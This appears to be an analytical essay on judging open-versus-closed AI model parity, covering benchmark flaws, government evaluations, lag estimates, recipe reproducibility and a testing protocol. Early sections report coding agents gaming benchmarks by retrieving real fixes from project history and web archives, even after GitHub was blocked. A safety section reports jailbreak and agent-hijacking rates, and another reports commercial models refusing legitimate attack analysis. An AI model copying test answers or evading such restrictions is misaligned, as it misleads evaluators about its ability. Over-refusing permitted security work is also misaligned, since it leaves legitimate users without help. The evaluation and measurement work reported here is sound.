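OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation on July 8, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%. Yet the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of tasks are broken, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third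 of the broken ones. Some of these have tests that accept incomplete work, but agents can also pass by finding the answers.

### Agents that look up the answer

At Poolside, a company that develops coding models, a model's score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20%, to about 64%, over one weekend of reinforcement learning, which would have put it first on the leaderboard. The team became suspicious because other benchmarks showed no such jump. Their account, *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin), explains that each task came with a copy of the project's full history, including changes made after the fault appeared. The model had searched this history and copied the real fix.

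Removing the later history solved only part of the problem. Agents also tried to download the project from GitHub, and when the team blocked GitHub, they searched web archives and software packages for a finished version. Blocking the whole internet isn't always possible, because some tasks require downloads. It would also make the test less realistic, since programmers routinely look things up. The team found similar behaviour in other companies' agents, including a GPT-5.4 agent that searched for the solution to a Terminal-Bench task.

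This inflates scores without any contamination, because the model finds the answer during the test. Decontaminating the training data does nothing to prevent it.

Looking up solutions during a test can raise a model's score substantially. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful SWE-bench Pro solutions. Its score dropped sharply when the testers removed the project history and restricted internet access. Jain works at Cursor, which sells a competing coding tool, but the result fits other evidence. According to NIST, the US standards agency, Scale AI found that blocking a website that hosts many benchmarks reduced models' performance by about 15%. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds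 roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

A parity claim can be wrong if the two models look up answers at different rates. Suppose an open and a closed model both score 60%, but the closed model copied half its solutions and the open model copied none. The open model may be better at programming. If the open model had copied half its solutions instead, the claim of parity would be false.

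Adams and colleagues told the agent not to copy existing solutions, which reduced the copying but didn't end it. They are also developing LLM judges to flag known tricks, and people review samples for new ones. For a later model, described in *Introducing Laguna S 2.1*, Poolside published the full record of every attempt in its final tests, so outsiders can look for copied answers themselves. Checking a parity claim this way would require the same records for the closed model.

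## Independent tests of open models and the gap in months

An outside tester can avoid many of these problems by running the open and closed models itself, on tests it chose before seeing any scores. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It found that V4 matched GPT-5, and so estimated that V4 was eight months behind. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was level with the much newer Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

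### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains. It had committed to the set in advance, so it couldn't drop a test after seeing the results. Two were held-out benchmarks, PortBench and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private. In PortBench, an agent receives a working command-line program and has to rewrite it in another programming language. The score is the share of hidden tests that the new version passes. The semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen.

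CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on rented servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To check the setup, it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond. This test would expose a badly configured model, but it could miss a fault that appears only when the model calls tools, because GPQA needs only short answers.

On the agent tasks, every model worked in the same simple harness with the same budget. CAISI counts the budget in weighted tokens, and its later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the weights:

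$$W = \text{output} + 0.23 \times \text{unique input} + 0.02 \times \text{total input}$$

Total input is much larger than unique input because an agent rereads its history at every step. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens, reads 500,000 tokens of new material and processes 20 million input tokens in all. Its weighted total is 200,000 + 115,000 + 400,000 = 715,000 tokens. That is within the one million limit for PortBench and the security tasks, but over the 500,000 limit for SWE-bench Verified.

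| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| | PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| | GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
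| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| Overall score | | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

In science and maths, V4 is level with Opus 4.6 or slightly ahead, consistent with DeepSeek's figures. It trails Opus by 14 points on the security tasks, 16 on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2. The 5-point gap on SWE-bench Verified could be due to chance, since V4's score alone has a standard error of 2.8 points. The PortBench gap is less likely to be due to chance, although V4's standard error there is 5.4 points.

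### Putting nine tests on one scale

The overall scores come from item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams. It estimates how able each student is and how difficult each question is from the same set of answers. CAISI treats the models as students and the benchmark tasks as questions. If model i has ability θ_i and task j has difficulty δ_j, then

$$P(\text{model } i \text{ solves task } j)=\sigma(\theta_i-\delta_j)$$

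The function σ is the one in the Bradley–Terry formula, except that here a model competes with a task instead of another model. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are e raised to the power θ_i − δ_j. When two models A and B attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels:

$$\frac{\text{odds}_A}{\text{odds}_B}=e^{\theta_A-\theta_B}$$

CAISI scores ability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scores 1260 and V4 scores 800, and this 460-point lead gives GPT-5.5 about 12.5 times V4's odds (3^(460/200)). GPT-5.5 would therefore solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 solves half the time, and about 58% of those that V4 solves 10% of the time. Opus 4.6 leads V4 by 199 points, which gives it about three times V4's odds, so it would solve about 75% of the tasks that V4 solves half the time.

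These ratios apply to single tasks and overstate the gap to expect between benchmark averages. For example, if V4 solved three tasks 99%, 50% and 1% of the time, it would average 50%. With 12.5 times the odds on each task, GPT-5.5 would solve them 99.9%, 93% and 11% of the time and average 68%. The models would differ by 43 points on the middle task but only 18 on average, because their success rates would be closer on the easy and hard tasks.

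CAISI fitted its statistical model to results from 16 benchmarks and 35 AI models. An AI model can get a score without attempting every task, and CAISI used the same method to estimate V4's result on the security benchmark from a subset of that benchmark's tasks. Each domain has equal weight, as does each benchmark within a domain. V4's result on ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract-reasoning test in the table, therefore counts about as much as its three maths results together.

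Two simplifications affect how much one can read into the overall score. The formula gives each model a single ability, although V4 is roughly level with Opus 4.6 in maths and well behind it in security. It also treats every task as equally informative. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) describes the common two-parameter version, which adds a discrimination a_j for each task:

$$P(\text{model } i \text{ solves task } j)=\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i-b_j)\big)$$

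Here b_j is the difficulty. A task with an unreliable answer key might have a discrimination of 0.25. The ability gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 would then raise the odds of success by a factor of only 1.9, so GPT-5.5 would succeed 65% of the time where V4 succeeds half the time. CAISI chose the one-parameter version because it is simple and predicts results well. The choice is reasonable, but it gives flawed tasks, like many in SWE-bench Verified, as much weight as sound ones.

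### Objections to the eight-month figure

Nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench, and outsiders also have to take CAISI's word that it chose the benchmarks in advance. Its previous evaluation of a Chinese model, in December 2025, used only four of these nine benchmarks. Replacing older tests is normal as models improve, but a dated list published beforehand would let outsiders verify the claim. V4 trails Opus 4.6 by almost as much on the public security benchmark as on PortBench, so the private test isn't the only evidence of a gap.

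The choice of domains matters more, because a suite with only science and maths would have confirmed DeepSeek's claim. But even the small GPT-5.4 mini scores between 90% and 93% on the three maths tests, so these tests barely distinguish strong models. An earlier CAISI (2025) evaluation also found strong maths results alongside weaker results elsewhere. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 by 93.1% to 91.8% on SMT 2025 but solved only 40.0% of a set of security tasks, against GPT-5's 73.5%. CAISI's suite leaves out writing, images, long documents and customer service, so its figure is weak evidence about those uses.

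Another objection is that the results table has no column for GPT-5, the model that V4 supposedly matches, or for GPT-5.4. CAISI's December evaluation gives GPT-5's scores on the four shared benchmarks, and V4 beats all of them: 74% to 63.0% on SWE-bench Verified, 90% to 86.9% on GPQA, 97% to 91.9% on OTIS-AIME and 96% to 91.8% on SMT. CAISI may have changed its settings between the two evaluations, but if it didn't, GPT-5 must have done better than V4 on other tests for the two to match overall. The table is therefore stronger evidence that V4 trails Opus 4.6 than that it is exactly eight months behind.

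The table also has no Gemini model. Adding one could only lengthen the lag or leave it unchanged, because the lag runs from the earliest closed model that reached V4's level.

Comparing models at an equal token budget also leaves out price, which is often the main reason to choose an open model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4 Pro at the developers' list prices. A user could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, which would help on any task where a program can identify a successful attempt.

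CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American AI to lead. In CAISI's announcement of its first DeepSeek evaluation, in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". This is a good reason to check CAISI's choices for bias. One of its charts shows only the tests on which V4 lags, though the full table is on the same page. Other findings fit the government's position less well. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match in price and ability, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more.

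CAISI also took care to get good results from a Chinese model in its July assessment of GLM-5.2. It used a maths prompt supplied by the developer, Z.ai, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December, a lag of six months. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a private software test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% against 60.7% for Opus 4.8, making Z.ai the second Chinese developer whose claims looked weaker on that test.

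### Measuring lag

Lag is the time since a closed model first reached the score that an open model has now. If O(t) is the best open score on date t and C(s) is the best closed score on an earlier date s, the lag is

$$L(t)=t-\min\{s: C(s)\ge O(t)\}$$

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) applied this definition to the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on a common scale. On November 4, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. By December 3 no open model had scored higher, so the lag had grown to 93 days although neither model had changed.

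A lag at release is therefore always shorter than the lag users experience later. If a developer published a new model every 100 days and each was 60 days behind at release, the lag would grow from 60 to 160 days before each new release, averaging 110. Raschka's other figures for lag at release include 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

The best closed score also rises in steps, so a few points can change the lag by months. The leading American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323 to K3.1 Pro's 337. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level in June, so the 14-point difference adds 84 days to Ergo's lag. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

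In October 2025, Epoch AI used its composite Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate that open models were an average of three months and 7 points behind closed models. For the first months of 2026, it found a gap of four months and 8 points. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the top open model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

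Some estimates average many separate lags instead of using one composite score. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, measured 18 series of scores from Artificial Analysis for the company Doubleword and found an average lag of just under five months, with almost no change over time. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and about 110 crossings of score thresholds. It measures the time between a closed model first passing a threshold, usually a multiple of 5%, and an open model doing so. It found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

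| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on five domains | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on four domains | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models on a composite index | 4 months on average |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 in cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Dborin, June 2026 | Best open models, averaged over 18 series | Just under 5 months |
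| *How far behind are open models?* | Best open models on private tests | 8–10 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Best open models on public tests | 4–6 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on a composite index | 64 days at release, 93 on December 3 |

### Why the estimates differ

The most important difference for parity claims is that the gap is larger on private tests than on public ones. This would be expected if open developers train on tasks that resemble public benchmarks, or fail to remove all the test questions from their data. There are other possible explanations. All three reasoning tests in *How far behind are open models?* are private, so the larger gap may partly reflect the subject tested. People who run private tests often avoid sending the questions to a Chinese developer's own service, and the other hosts they use may run the model badly. OpenAI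 had access to some FrontierMath material, which could have helped closed models on a supposedly private test. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of the initial judgements about which crossings to count, and the writers overruled it in some cases.

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap for V4 agrees with the private-test estimate, and CAISI's suite included two held-out tests. The agreement is reassuring, but the two estimates are not fully independent because both use ARC-AGI-2.

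Averaging scores before measuring the lag can give a very different answer from averaging the lags, because skills that improve quickly have more influence on the lag in an averaged score. Suppose the best closed model gains 10 points a month in coding and 1 point a month in reasoning. An open model is one month behind in coding, or 10 points, and nine months behind in reasoning, or 9 points. Its average lag is five months. On the average of the two scores, it is 9.5 points behind a frontier that rises 5.5 points a month, so its lag is only 1.7 months.

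In Dborin's analysis, the lag on Artificial Analysis's main Intelligence Index had been shrinking since mid-2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on December 3, 2026. But much of the improvement came from coding, where open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two. On most other tests, the gap had grown moderately. Dborin presented the date as a warning about relying on one index. The warning was justified, since on December 3 Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind on a different index from the same company. The average of just under five months also has a weakness, because four of the 18 series are composites that overlap with the others.

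Composites also change as developers' priorities change. Lambert (2026) estimates in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that the focus of benchmarking moves every 12 to 18 months, most recently from maths and simple code to agents and then to specialised professional work. He argues that leading American companies pay high prices for new training environments, and that developers following them can buy the same ones later at a steep discount. If so, open models would catch up fastest on the skills that established tests measure and be furthest behind on the newest skills.

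*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) uses different tests for each period. It estimates how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of the period, and concludes that this time halves with each generation. In the reasoning period, an updated DeepSeek-R1 took 8.5 months to catch up with o1-preview. In the agent period, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. Open models do seem to be catching up faster, but six months is well over half of 8.5, and a trend based on three periods depends heavily on where each one starts.

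Judgements of Kimi K3 differ widely. It outscored Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' composite, but they preferred Fable for their own daily work. Raschka's index put K3 95 days behind at release. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed six months and wrote that "the months are denser now", meaning that the frontier advances more in each one. K3's published scores came from its maximum effort setting, which typically used far more tokens than its closed rivals did.

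Months are a poor unit for the size of a gap because the difference in ability also depends on how fast models improve. If GPT-5 scored about the same as V4 on CAISI's scale, the best closed model rose by roughly 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. At that pace, the margin of error on V4's score, 28 points either way, equals only half a month, much less than the differences between test suites. If progress were twice as fast, the same eight-month lag would mean a gap in ability twice as large.

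Lag also measures only how much earlier a closed model reached the same score. If an open model reaches 60% in June and the best closed model reached 60% in February, the lag is four months whether the best closed model now scores 62% or 95%. *How far behind are open models?* calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking question is how long open models will take to match today's best closed models, which can't be known until they do.

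### Unreleased models

All these estimates count from the day a closed model became public or the day a tester could use it. Developers often finish a model long before then. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4's training ended 218 days before its release. They assume Claude Mythos was finished in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before Fable 5 came out.

If an unreleased closed model had already reached the open model's score, counting it would move the earliest date in the lag formula back. The published lags are therefore lower bounds on the gap between what closed and open developers can build, though open developers' own release delays partly offset this. If Fable 5.1 had existed for 114 days before its release and K3.1 Pro for 30 days before its weights came out, the gap between the finished models would be 64 + 114 − 30 = 148 days, not 64. These delays are hypothetical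 because Raschka's data doesn't include either company's training dates for the two models.

Even with the bound, the published lag could be too long if an open model was served badly or a private test favoured closed models. The time between public releases is also the more useful figure for customers, because they can't buy an unreleased model.

Open models' lag on tests differs from the time before people use them for new kinds of work. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes three delays: the lag between releases, the time a particular user needs to switch, and the time before anyone deploys an attack or a defence. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in software vulnerability research, finds that open models repeated leading results in finding and validating real flaws within 10 to 14 months, whereas benchmarks put them about eight months behind. The 10- to 14-month figures are upper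 bounds, since an open model may have been able to do the work before anyone demonstrated it.

### The British and American tests of Kimi K3

Governments track how far open models lag behind closed ones in cybersecurity because the lag gives defenders time to prepare. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The range reflects two kinds of test. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. UK AISI had fewer long tests and considers them weaker evidence. It also says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it didn't tune its setup for them.

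The two governments then tested Kimi K3 together, before Moonshot released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results from a 32-step test on a simulated company network and from ExploitBench, a public benchmark with 41 tasks.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
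| Full completions of the network in 10 attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| ExploitBench tasks with the most severe outcome, of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 was clearly ahead of GLM-5.2 and well behind the best closed models. Its one full completion shows it could sometimes do the whole task, so part of the difference on that test was in reliability. K3 never achieved the most severe outcome on ExploitBench.

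The comparison has limits. Moonshot's hosting arrangements restricted which tests the two institutes could run, and K3's overall cyber score comes from ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wider than other models'. The simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes also switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, which ordinary customers can't do.

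Open models had improved considerably by December. In an update that month, UK AISI reported that Moonshot's K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest one. UK AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". It had earlier warned that open models might not repeat the large jump that closed models made in spring 2026, but K3.1 Pro apparently did so within months. The December result is the best independent support so far for a claim of parity with a named closed model, but it covers only one domain, and Claude Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's best model.

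### Parity in safety

The lags above don't measure how models respond to harmful requests or malicious instructions. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when tested with a common jailbreak, wording meant to get around a model's refusals. The American models complied with 8%. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which instructions planted in the material an agent is working with divert it from the user's task. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on leading American models.

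These results describe one developer's models in 2025, and not every open model is easy to hijack. In its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none succeeded. Against attacks that an automated system kept refining, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open models but not as long as the American closed ones. Safety behaviour can evidently improve along with capability if the developer works on it.

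A single refusal rate can also mislead. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused on ten agent tasks that involved similar skills without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but more often than American ones.

The next version, GLM-5.3, did much worse in tests by researchers at Anthropic, which sells the competing model Claude. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude with its safeguards on. Their result fits the direction of CAISI's findings on agent tasks, but the exact rates would be more convincing from a tester without a product in the comparison.

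The language of a test can also affect the results. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. A company that tested the model only in English could easily miss the difference.

For an open model, all these rates describe only the version its developer released. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away, so CAISI treats its results from prompting alone as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, add filters and ban accounts, so an open and a closed model with the same refusal rates at release could carry quite different risks a month later.

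Safeguards hinder legitimate users too, and capability scores for closed models don't reflect this when testers switch the safeguards off. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* cites a case at Hugging Face, which hosts many open models. Commercial models refused to analyse material from a live attack on the company, so its staff used a copy of GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

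## Rerunning a recipe and a protocol for confirming parity

Outsiders can test how good a finished model is, but those tests can't show whether its published recipe would produce the same model again. How much outsiders can check depends on what the developer released.

### What each release lets outsiders check

Outsiders who have a model's final weights can repeat its tests. If they also have the intermediate checkpoints, they can test the model before and after each stage, which measures the stage's effect without any training. With the data and code as well, they can retrain the model, either as it was or with a stage left out or one ingredient changed.

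| Release | Final weights | Intermediate checkpoints | Post-training data | Training code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tülu 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| K2-Horizon | Yes | Yes | Pipelines for regenerating it | Yes |
| Rufus-Air | Not offered | Not offered | Public datasets for SFT | Public components, without Amazon's adaptations |
| Kimi K3 | Yes | No | No | Some infrastructure only |

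Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 allow all of these checks. Outsiders can also search Olmo 3's pretraining data for test questions, but they can't search the pretraining data of Llama 3.1, the base model for Tülu 3.

The K2-Horizon team released 380 checkpoints across its six models, logs of 58 training runs and 17 code repositories. *K2-Horizon* lists 21.6 terabytes of training data, all of it for pretraining. Outsiders have to regenerate the data for later stages with the released pipelines. The new examples would differ from the originals, so a retrained model could score differently even if every setting matched. Outsiders can still use the checkpoints to run the flagship's final SFT stage without the five experts, which is the missing comparison.

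Chang and colleagues document the Rufus-Air recipe down to the exact versions of the main software, but without the weights, outsiders can't check any score in the results table unless they first train the model. By contrast, anyone with enough hardware can test Kimi K3, but nobody outside Moonshot can retrain it. *Kimi K3*, an independent set of research notes, reports six engineering repositories under permissive licences and a more restrictive licence on the weights. The notes describe post-training that produces nine experts, for different domains and levels of reasoning effort, and distils them into one model. To repeat it, outsiders would need the training tasks for all nine experts.

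Licences can also prevent a rerun. One of Rufus-Air's 17 SFT datasets is licensed for research use only, so a company couldn't use the exact mixture to build a commercial product.

### Attempts to reproduce published recipes

DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025 but withheld its training data and code, which several groups tried to recreate. Hugging Face's Open R1 project planned to start with the easiest part, training smaller models on R1's outputs, and then attempt the reinforcement learning.

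Distillation worked well for others too, as the small OpenThinker model's gains showed. But training on R1's outputs can't reveal how DeepSeek made R1, because the finished model is the teacher.

The DAPO team tried to reproduce DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The team's five changes to GRPO raised the model's AIME 2024 score to about the level DeepSeek had reported, but the team couldn't know whether DeepSeek had used the same changes. The model was also far smaller than R1.

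An open recipe lets other groups start from the original data. Djuhera and colleagues improved two smaller models with Tülu 3's preference data, which is good evidence that the preference stage works outside Ai2, although they did not reproduce the 70-billion-parameter model's scores. Zhang, Liu and Wei post-trained a small Olmo 3 model only to test contamination detectors, so their work provides little evidence about whether rerunning the recipe would reproduce Ai2's scores.

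Even a careful description can omit something a rerun needs. The Amazon team didn't record which version it used of Harbor, the framework that defines its coding-agent tasks. It also generated about 27,000 instruction-following prompts, and a rerun would have to generate new ones unless Amazon shared the originals. The search tests fetch live web pages, so a correct rerun a year later could get a different score. For that reason, the team considers search scores comparable only if the tests ran in the same period.

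### The cost of one rerun

SFT is the largest expense in the Rufus-Air recipe that Chang and colleagues could account for. It ran for about 13 days on 64 machines, or nodes, with eight H200 GPUs each:

$$64 \times 13 \times 8 \times 24 \approx 160{,}000\ \text{GPU-hours}$$

Rental rates vary with the provider and the length of the contract. Each dollar per GPU-hour adds about $160,000 to the cost of the full run. The table uses three illustrative rates.

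| Part of SFT | GPU-hours | At $2 an hour | At $4 an hour | At $8 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three epochs | 160,000 | $320,000 | $640,000 | $1,280,000 |
| Up to the checkpoint used for later stages | 86,000 | $172,000 | $344,000 | $688,000 |
| One epoch | 54,000 | $108,000 | $216,000 | $432,000 |

To rebuild Rufus-Air, a team needs only the middle row, because the later stages started from step 3,799 of 7,112. The team would have to keep the original three-epoch learning-rate schedule and stop early. With eight nodes instead of 64, this would take about eight weeks. Stopping after one epoch would probably give similar benchmark scores, but it would produce a different starting point for reinforcement learning.

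Chang and colleagues don't give running times for the reinforcement learning stages, so nobody can calculate the total exactly. They give the number of steps and GPUs for five of the seven: coding, instruction-following, general-agent, search and RLHF. If every step took an hour, these five would use about 30,000 GPU-hours, less than a fifth of the full SFT run. Sandboxes, search calls and LLM judges would be extra. SFT also took longer than reinforcement learning for the K2-Horizon flagship (8.6 days against 4.7), although the experts trained in parallel.

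A rerun is cheaper than developing the recipe. The Amazon team tried several learning rates, and peak rates six and ten times the one it chose made training unstable. It also paid for RLHF runs that failed. Another team can skip those experiments, but it should budget for its own mistakes.

### What a smaller rerun can show

Running the recipe on a smaller model costs much less, but the results may differ. The K2-Horizon team found that its maths recipe made the 0.9-billion-parameter model's entropy collapse, meaning that its token choices lost their variety. Alternating between maths and coding solved the problem. Long agent training also made small models prone to repetitive loops, so the 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter models needed an additional stage of preference training. Someone who tested the maths recipe only on the smallest model could have wrongly concluded that it didn't work.

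A small rerun is most useful for comparing two versions of one stage, such as the search stage with and without division by the standard deviation. If one version performs better at two model sizes, it will probably do so at a third, though the gain may differ. A small model's scores can't confirm that a large model matches Claude.

Rerunning a single stage at full size avoids this uncertainty but requires the checkpoint the stage started from. Outsiders have those checkpoints for Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon. For Rufus-Air, they would need to run 86,000 GPU-hours of SFT before they could test the reasoning stage, and use still more compute to reach the coding stage.

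It makes sense to choose a stage with a large claimed effect, because confirming it takes fewer runs. Suppose benchmark scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. By the formula for comparing recipes, confirming the 2.2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified from Rufus-Air's coding-agent stage would take about 13 runs with the stage and 13 without it. For the 14-point gain on IFBench from the instruction-following stage, one run with the stage and one without it would probably be enough.

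An outsider could also test the data and the reward without repeating SFT by applying the instruction-following stage to the official GLM-4.5-Air, which anyone can download. At an hour per step, the stage's 90 steps on 64 GPUs would use 5,760 GPU-hours, or about $12,000 to $46,000 at the rates above. However, GLM-4.5-Air starts at 33.6 on IFBench, far below the 63.8 from which Amazon's stage began, so a similar gain would be easier to achieve.

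### A protocol for testing a parity claim

The steps below are in order because the early ones prevent a tester from adjusting the comparison after seeing the results.

1. State the claim and the equivalence margin. Name both models, the tasks and the settings, and say whether the claim is that the models are equal or only that the open one is no worse. Decide how to count refusals. On Moonshot's in-house coding test, Claude Fable 5 refused one task of 80 and its safeguards passed 13 to a weaker model, according to the model card for *Kimi K3*. Counting all 14 as failures could lower its score by as much as 17.5 points. A buyer should count what the service actually delivers, while someone studying the model's underlying ability should report those tasks separately.

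2. Fix the versions. For the open model, record a checksum of the weights and the software that runs them. For the closed model, record the exact version name and the dates of testing, then repeat a sample of tasks at the end to see whether the service has changed.

3. Commit to a suite that includes held-out tests. Publish a dated list of the benchmarks, scoring rules and number of attempts before running anything. For *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), a comparison of an open and a closed model as simulated survey respondents, the researchers documented their choice of models in a registration on the Open Science Framework, a public site for research plans. For private questions, the tester can publish a checksum, which allows an auditor to confirm later that they haven't changed.

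4. Reproduce one developer score for each model. CAISI did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPQA Diamond. If the claim concerns agents, at least one of the reproduced scores should come from a task that uses tools.

5. Run both models in a common harness with equal budgets, then run each in its own best harness. Limit the cost or the number of tokens, and report what each model used. Save every output so that others can regrade it.

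6. Report paired intervals, with repeated attempts grouped by task. In the earlier example of equally good models that disagree on 11% of tasks, confirming only that the open model is no more than 3 points worse takes about 760 tasks instead of 1,050.

7. Check for contamination and copied answers. Ask both models to recite test questions, compare their scores on old and newly written questions, and read a sample of the agents' full records.

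8. If the claim concerns the recipe, rerun at least one stage. Compare the result with a run that omits the stage, using the same starting checkpoint and tests.

### Kimi K3 against Claude Opus 4.8

Moonshot's July announcement, *Kimi K3*, describes the model as "consistently outperforming other tested models", apart from Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining models include Claude Opus 4.8, so the announcement implies that K3 is at least as good as Opus 4.8. Moonshot has since released K3.1 Pro, but K3 is a good case for the protocol because its testing notes are unusually detailed.

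| Step | Status for K3 against Opus 4.8 | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and margin | Models named, no margin given | Moonshot |
| Versions and weights | Weights released, but many outside scores came earlier | Moonshot |
| Suite with held-out tests | One private test of office work | Artificial Analysis |
| Developer score reproduced | Close match on DeepSWE for K3 | DeepSWE's leaderboard |
| Equal budgets, common and best harnesses | Common harness on some tests, no equal budget | Moonshot and DeepSWE's leaderboard |
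| Paired intervals | None in the model card | – |
| Contamination | No check in the model card | – |
| Stage rerun | Not needed for a claim about the model | – |

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted 30 wins for K3 over Opus in the 35 rows of Moonshot's first table. In the longer table on the model card, K3 leads in 43 of 45 rows. Random error is a poor explanation for such a consistent lead. Favourable benchmarks, favourable harnesses or training aimed at the tests could still explain it.

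Scores from outside testers make it less likely that Moonshot's harnesses favoured K3. For ten of the 45 rows, Moonshot copied both models' scores from Artificial Analysis, the testing company Vals AI or a benchmark's own leaderboard. K3 leads Opus in all ten, although by half a point or less in two. On the DeepSWE leaderboard, K3 scored 67.3 in a harness that Moonshot didn't write, close to its 67.5 in Moonshot's own. Opus scored 59.0. However, Moonshot chose which outside results to include.

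K3 also does well in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. When both models run in it, K3 scores higher on SWE-Marathon (42.0 to 40.0), SpreadsheetBench 2 (34.8 to 31.6) and Moonshot's in-house coding test (73.7 to 71.7), but slightly lower on OfficeQA Pro (63.3 to 63.9). The gaps are small and Moonshot ran the comparisons itself, but the results don't suggest that K3 depends on a harness built for it.

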